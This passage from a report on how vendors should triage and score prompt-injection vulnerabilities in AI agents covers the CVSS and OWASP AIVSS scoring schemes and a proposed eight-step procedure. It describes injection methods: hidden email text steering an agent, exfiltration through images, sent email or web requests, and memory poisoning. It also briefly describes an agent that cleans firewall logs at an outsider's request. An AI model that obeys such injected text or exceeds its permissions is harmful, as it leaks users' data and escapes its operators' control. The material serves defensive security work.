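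Raters also disagree with themselves. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four ordinary software vulnerabilities. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same four again, and 68% changed at least one severity rating. That is the share we would expect if each rating had an independent chance of about one in four of changing. User interaction was among the properties people scored least consistently, and it is also the one on which Microsoft's treatment of Copilot attacks is hard to predict. So when a rating rises after a fuller exploit, it might have risen anyway if someone else, or the same person on another day, had scored the first report.

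In the case of the changed email address, the reporter and the vendor agreed on a score of 8.1 through Huntr, a bounty platform, while the American government's database gives the same flaw 3.5. The higher score includes an account takeover that nobody had claimed or demonstrated. Here the vendor agreed to a higher rating than the proof supported, the opposite of what critics accuse vendors of doing.

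Software that rates reports may also overrate them. Feng and colleagues had eight language models, most of them well behind current ones, score 240 reports from Huntr. Every prompting set-up rated at least 45% of them above the agreed score. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort HackerOne reports into valid and invalid, it recognised only 28% of the invalid ones in the test set. If vendors hand more of this work to models, there could be fewer complaints about underrating and a longer queue of supposedly serious reports.

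A study of human triage would need only about 250 randomly chosen reports to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, if the true rate were around 20%. The experts rating the reports would need to know what the product can do, and some of them would have to rate reports with the exploit removed, to show how much difference the exploit makes. The sample must come from the vendors' or platforms' own files, because the public archive is heavily skewed toward accepted reports. Reviewers had accepted 86% of the HackerOne reports that Zheng and colleagues collected, whereas Google changed a product after about one in six of its early AI reports.

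## How triage should change for AI agents

Rating a flaw by the harm shown so far works reasonably well for software with a narrow job. But an agent can take many actions, and an attacker who controls its instructions can choose among them. Ines's "pineapple" proves that a stranger can give the assistant instructions. Her report can't show how much damage the stranger could do, because that depends mostly on what the vendor has connected to the assistant.

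### How an agent changes the impact of a flaw

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a website runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. David C therefore tells designers to assume that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

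One email can make an agent use several of its tools in turn. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, describes a message that makes an email agent search the inbox and other internal sources for sensitive information, send what it finds to the attacker, and then delete the message. A researcher who demonstrates only the deletion has found the same weakness as one who demonstrates the theft.

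Sometimes an attacker needs hardly any skill because the agent's permissions are so broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to almost any file. When someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it does both.

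An agent's memory spreads the damage from an attack over time, as the attacks on ChatGPT showed. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker spends weeks giving a marketing agent harmless-looking advice, such as treating a certain kind of website as a good source. Eventually the agent publishes an article full of the attacker's links. A triager who rated each saved instruction by its immediate effect would find nothing wrong.

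The impact can also grow after the vendor has closed the report. In the agencies' example, a company checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first installs the agent, and other agents later come to rely on that agent. Severity ratings can become outdated in the same way. If a vendor closes the pineapple report in March because the assistant can only write summaries, then lets the assistant send email in June, nobody has a reason to revisit the March rating.

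Finally, one company may make the model, another the application and a third the connection to the user's files, while the customer chooses the permissions. Each can truthfully respond to a vulnerability report by saying that the harm happens in somebody else's part. Anthropic and the developers who built on its MCP standard had a similar dispute.

### A procedure in eight steps

The procedure below combines proposals from several people and organisations with some new steps. The combination is also new, and no vendor appears to have tried all of it.

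1. List the untrusted text, private data, tools and memory that each part of the agent can reach.
2. Rate the worst action an attacker could reach, alongside the action shown.
3. Accept a harmless marker in a test account as proof.
4. Record how many attempts succeeded.
5. Name the root cause.
6. Decide whether to fix the flaw separately from whether to pay for it.
7. Tell every supplier whose part is involved.
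8. Reopen the rating when the agent's capabilities change.

The list in the first step follows from David C's advice and from OWASP, which expects assessors to know an agent's tools, memory and data flows before they score anything. A vendor would write it once for each product and keep it current. David C also passes on a test from Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't send email from the user's account, so a model reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. The vendor can look for harm in any tool that fails this test.

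### Rating the worst reachable action

Microsoft already has a rule of this kind for Windows. If an attacker can combine a vulnerability with the product's intended behaviour to achieve a more serious class of attack, Microsoft rates the vulnerability at that class. Its example is a flaw that gives an attacker extra privileges and, combined with intended behaviour, lets the attacker run code remotely.

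Extending this to agents is a new suggestion, but a small step. An email agent sends email by design. If a stranger's text can steer the agent, and the agent can send email while reading that text, the vendor should rate the flaw as a possible leak, even if the reporter has shown only that the text can change a summary. Vendors have mostly treated "by design" as a reason to close a report, but under this approach it would be a reason to raise the rating.

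In the same document, Microsoft gives its lowest grade to a fake dialog box that is dangerous only if the attacker also has a separate browser bug. Triagers applying the rule may therefore count what the product is meant to do, but not vulnerabilities that nobody has found. Russell's commands inside Copilot's sandbox would have kept their low rating, because harm required an escape that he hadn't discovered. Rehberger's first memory report would have received a higher one, because OpenAI already knew that some of its apps could leak data through images.

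The worst action an attacker can trigger depends on how the customer has set up the agent. For Windows servers, Microsoft rates a lasting change to data as important if it can happen in a common or default set-up, and as moderate if it requires a specific set-up. An agent vendor could similarly rate the worst action possible under its default settings and add a note about riskier settings.

Microsoft doesn't publish how often the Windows rule changes a rating, so there is no evidence on whether the rule makes ratings more accurate. But Microsoft's use of it does show that a large vendor can apply such a rule without rating everything critical.

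### Harmless proof and a count of attempts

Public bodies already accept harmless demonstrations. According to ITPro's *MoD launches bug bounty programme*, the UK's Ministry of Defence asks for a "benign and non-destructive" proof of concept so that it can triage reports quickly and accurately. This is easier for the ministry because it doesn't pay for reports, so it doesn't have to keep weak claims from earning a reward.

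For agents, some harmless markers are more informative than others. If Ines gets the agent to email the word "pineapple" to her second test account, instead of only putting it in a summary, she also shows that her text can trigger the sending tool. Neither test moves anyone's data, but the email leaves the triager much less to infer.

She should also write down how often it worked. In a joint post, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, say they want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. An identifier for the session would let the vendor find the successful run in its records. Professional Security notes that the advice draws on the institute's experience of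 judging a contest in attacking agents.

OpenAI's safety bounty already uses success rates, but as a 50% threshold. Under the change proposed here, the vendor would weigh the count as one fact in the report, along with the number of people exposed. The DEF CON trial also relied on counts, though few participants proved a systematic problem.

### Naming the root cause

Thacker illustrates the problem with three bugs in one email assistant. All three start with a hidden instruction in an email and end with the attacker reading the user's messages, but each needs its own repair:

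| How the data leaves | Repair |
|---|---|
| The assistant displays an image from the attacker's server | Ask before loading outside images, or allow only trusted sites |
| The assistant emails the attacker | Ask the user before sending |
| The assistant opens a web page on the attacker's server | Allow no web requests, ask first, or open only addresses the user supplied |

A vendor that files all three under "prompt injection" may treat the second and third as duplicates of the first. Thacker says this has happened and has cost him and other researchers money. Treating the reports as duplicates can also leave two of the vulnerabilities unfixed. He asks researchers to use titles such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", so the product team knows what to change.

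Good names also help triagers identify real duplicates. Suppose 30 people report differently worded injections, of which 18 leak data through images, seven through email and five through web requests. If triagers file the reports by wording, they get 30 cases. If they file them all as "prompt injection", they get one case and 29 duplicates. Filing by root cause gives them three cases, one for each repair.

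One bounty programme already pays by what the attacker can make the application do. 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $1,000 to $5,000 for reading data without permission, $2,500 to $7,500 for changing it, and $5,000 to $15,000 for running commands or taking similar actions. An injection that affects only what the model writes belongs in a different category. These classes are clearer than "prompt injection", but they can still overlap. Ines's inbox leak reads private data, and it also makes the application contact the attacker's server, which 0DIN lists under execution. She could earn at most $5,000 if the leak is classed as reading data, or $15,000 if it is classed as execution.

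### Separating the repair from the reward

A vendor has good reason to demand strong proof before it pays, because money attracts false reports. That reason doesn't apply to deciding whether to fix something, since the vendor can run its own test. An earlier version of the Copilot bounty page came close to separating the two decisions. Microsoft offered public credit and points in its recognition scheme to people whose submissions led to a fix but didn't qualify for an award.

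The hard part is deciding what to pay when the vendor's own engineers discover that a modest report points to a serious flaw. If the vendor pays only for what the reporter showed, researchers will keep building exploits before reporting, and the flaw stays unfixed in the meantime. If it pays in full for the worst effect its engineers find, people may send hundreds of one-line reports and hope that one leads to a serious flaw. A reasonable compromise is to pay at once for the demonstrated effect and add a supplement if the vendor's tests confirm a worse one. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the right size of the supplement is a guess.

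### Other suppliers and later changes

The vendor that receives a report should pass it on, because it knows whose model and connections its product uses and the reporter often doesn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. FLARE-AI lets a reporter send one form to several developers, but nobody has measured whether this speeds up repairs.

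Notifying companies may achieve little on its own, since most of the products on OX Security's MCP list were still unpatched when OX published. Telling more companies also raises the chance that the details leak. A vendor could first tell the suppliers that can block the attack, and tell the rest once a fix exists.

OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a system gains an agent, tool, model, memory store or outside connection, when new methods of attack appear, and at scheduled reviews. A vendor could apply this to closed reports without rereading them all if it recorded why it closed each one. For example, when it adds an email tool, it should bring up every report it closed because the system "cannot send data out". GitLab already reopens a report if a later one shows that closing it was a mistake. Reopening reports because the product has changed is a new step, and there are no results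 for it yet.

### One email report, handled both ways

Suppose Ines's vendor has turned its assistant into an agent. It reads each email as it arrives, can search the user's inbox and the company's shared files, replies without asking, and keeps notes for later sessions. Ines sends her second account a message with hidden text, and the agent's summary opens with "pineapple" in 12 of 20 attempts. She reports only this result.

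Because the victim no longer has to ask for a summary, the altered summary has a CVSS score of 5.3 if the engineer records a low loss of integrity, but still 0.0 if the engineer sees no loss.

Under the new procedure, the engineer sees from the list that the model reading incoming mail can also search files and send replies. The engineer replaces Ines's hidden text with an instruction to reply with the contents of a dummy file. The new instruction works in five of 20 attempts. A high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity give a score of 8.2.

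| | Present approach | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Request to Ines | Show some harm | None, since she has given a marker and a count |
| Severity | 0.0 or 5.3 | 5.3 shown, 8.2 reachable |
| Title | Prompt injection in summaries | Agent sends files to strangers without approval |
| Likely repair | A new standing instruction to the model, if anything | Approval before the agent writes to an outside address |
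| If Ines doesn't reply | The report closes after 30 days | The repair goes ahead |

An engineer can also test the approval step without involving the model, as with a block on outside images.

Suppose a second vendor sells an agent with the same features but a safer design. One model reads incoming mail and has no tools. Another can send email but sees only what the user types, never the summaries. Ines's test gives the same result, 12 out of 20. If the triager works from a list of capabilities for the whole product, the list includes "sends email", and the score rises to 8.2 even though no stranger can get data out. The first approach would have correctly left the score at 5.3 or less.

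This mistake is especially unfortunate because the second vendor has done what Willison and Bista recommend. It is why the first step is to make a list for each part of the agent. Even with these lists, some harmless reports will receive high ratings for a while. A path may exist in principle that the model almost never takes, because harmful instructions tend to work less often than harmless ones, as *BrowseSafe++* showed. The higher rating should therefore be provisional until the engineer's test, and the vendor should lower it if repeated attempts fail.

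### Severity scores for agents

Several groups have proposed severity scores for agents, as Westcott (2026) describes in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*. Westcott calls scoring agents and language models one of the hardest current problems in vulnerability management. The most developed system is OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). OWASP released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026) in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

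AIVSS starts from a CVSS version 4.0 score, B, and uses features of the agent to close part of the gap between B and 10:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1: how far the agent acts without approval, its tools, its reliance on ordinary language for instructions, its use of context, its unpredictability, how hard its decisions are to trace, its lasting memory, its ability to change identity, its links to other agents, and its ability to modify itself. T is 1 if the flaw has been used in real attacks, 0.97 if there is a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is theoretical. M is 1 with weak protection, 0.83 with partial and 0.67 with strong.

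Under OWASP's AIVSS, a flaw with a base score of 5.0 in an agent whose factors add up to 7 scores 8.4 (high) if there is a detailed walkthrough and 6.8 (medium) if it is only theoretical. Real attacks would raise the walkthrough's score only to 8.5. OWASP keeps that last difference small because an injection consists of ordinary words and other AI systems can turn a description into an attack. It also tells assessors to use the walkthrough's multiplier, 0.97, by default. Assessors who follow this advice don't wait for a working exploit, so the scoring rules largely remove the bias described in this report's title.

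The formula is weaker at measuring what an attacker can reach. Tools are one of ten factors, with the same weight as the difficulty of tracing decisions. If the vendor in the example removes all the agent's tools, the agent can no longer send or delete anything, but the score is still high, falling only from 8.4 to 7.9. OWASP's examples include an attack that slowly steers an assistant with no relevant tools into giving inaccurate answers. The attack scores 2.1 under CVSS and 7.1 under AIVSS.

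M can lower scores substantially. With strong protection the maximum score is 6.7, so no flaw can rank above medium. With partial protection, none can rank as critical. A vendor that wanted lower ratings could get them by overrating its own safeguards, though OWASP does ask for evidence that they work. OWASP calls the value for strong protection provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report data from real use.

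OWASP's project is also working on decision trees, which produce a priority instead of a number. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is a draft of one, and its introduction is still a placeholder. The priority depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how independently the agent acts, and how much of an organisation the agent can affect. Of the 27 possible combinations, one leads to "defer", seven to "scheduled", 11 to "out-of-cycle" and eight to "immediate".

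In this draft, a public proof of concept changes the priority in three of the nine combinations of agent and impact. Moving from a public proof of concept to real attacks changes it in eight of the nine. A private exploit alone doesn't change the priority, and a flaw in the most independent kind of agent with critical reach is "immediate" even without an exploit. This fits the idea of rating reachable harm quite well. But the lowest impact category includes the loss of "a single user's data", which makes sense for a company assessing its own systems but much less for a vendor whose million customers could each lose an inbox.

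Another proposal, PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, emphasises observed evidence over hypothetical worst cases. The move from a theoretical weakness to real attacks can change the total score by at most 1.5 points out of ten, because the component that covers it has 15% of the weight. The bounty platform Intigriti keeps CVSS for security flaws and works out a separate table with each customer for harmful output. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) gives the example of hateful language, which is worse in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page. Both companies sell these services, and neither source includes a test of whether the scores lead to better decisions.

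### What public agencies recommend

In May 2026, the six agencies advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also want systems to check permissions each time an agent uses them, because an attacker may be able to exploit an approval that was granted at start-up but is no longer appropriate. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but said security and oversight must develop alongside it.

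This advice is mainly for organisations that build or run agents, and doesn't cover how a vendor should grade an outsider's vulnerability report. If every customer followed it, the worst action an attacker could trigger would often do little harm. Vendors can't assume customers will follow it, since they sell email agents for people to use on their email.

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute come closer to addressing triage. Their joint post covers ways to bypass AI safeguards, and the passage that Parsons (2026) quotes in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* includes agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection. They recommend reports that are easy to reproduce, a clear scope, and an internal review before a programme opens. They leave two of the main difficulties for further research: how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use, and how companies should work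 together on attacks that transfer between models. Judging severity is easier for a vendor that triages reports on its own agent, because it knows the default settings and which tools it supplies.

### Would everything become critical?

OWASP's worked examples give this objection some force. The ten flaws have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three are high. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equal, so a security team with those ten flaws would have seven tied for top priority. The examples all assume weak protection, so their scores are higher than a well-designed product's would be.

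Rating reports by the actions an attacker can reach should spread the ratings out more, because an agent that must ask before it sends anything has a lower worst case than one that doesn't. If nearly all of a vendor's injection reports are still critical, the ratings may be accurate. That would mean nearly every part of its agent can both read strangers' text and do serious damage, and one design change might lower all the ratings together. OWASP similarly advises limiting the agent's independence, tools or memory before patching the flaw when most of a score comes from the agent's features rather than the flaw.

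Queues would probably grow at first. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute warn that triage can be expensive, and under the new procedure engineers would run tests that reporters used to run. As an invented example, suppose a vendor receives 100 reports with only a harmless marker, and in 30 of them an attacker could reach something serious. The list flags 50 reports, including all 30, and each takes an engineer four hours to test, or 200 hours in total. If half of the 30 reporters would have come back with an exploit anyway, the vendor finds 15 extra flaws at about 13 hours each. That is worth the time for an agent with access to people's email, but not for a chatbot that recommends films. The result depends heavily on how many harmless reports the list flags.

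### Bargury's case against reporting every injection

The security researcher Michael Bargury objects to reporting prompt injections one at a time. In mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that nobody can fix prompt injection. Blocking one prompt protects users very little because another will work, often on the same day, and calling the first one "fixed" makes customers feel safer than they are. In his view, vendors choose how much power to give an agent and how much risk to accept, and customers deserve to see successful injections because they demonstrate that choice.

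He compares prompt injections to malware. Security companies don't report each new malicious program privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. They publish its digital fingerprint so that others can recognise it. He would keep private reports for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct.

Måløy's experience with Copilot for Word supports the first part of the argument, since he got past Microsoft's repairs by changing his wording. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic about jailbreaks, and say that companies can usually fix one once they know about it. Both positions may be right if a company can block one technique while others still work. Safeguards may also improve gradually without a complete fix. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the AI Security Institute saw signs of improvement in two years of tests.

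The comparison with malware works less well because a company can load a malware fingerprint into the antivirus software on its own machines, but users of a hosted assistant usually have nowhere to install a filter. Injections are also easy to rephrase, which is why David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases. Publishing an injection therefore does more to help customers decide whether to trust an agent than to help them block the attack.

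Researchers and vendors can use the root cause to decide what should stay private. If a report only adds new wording to a weakness the vendor has already acknowledged in public, keeping it secret does little good, and the vendor can add the text to its tests without opening another case. If the report reveals an attack path that ordinary code can block, publishing it early puts users at risk for no good reason. Ines could post her pineapple sentence tomorrow without doing much harm, but she should give the vendor time to stop its agent from emailing files to strangers before she publishes that flaw.
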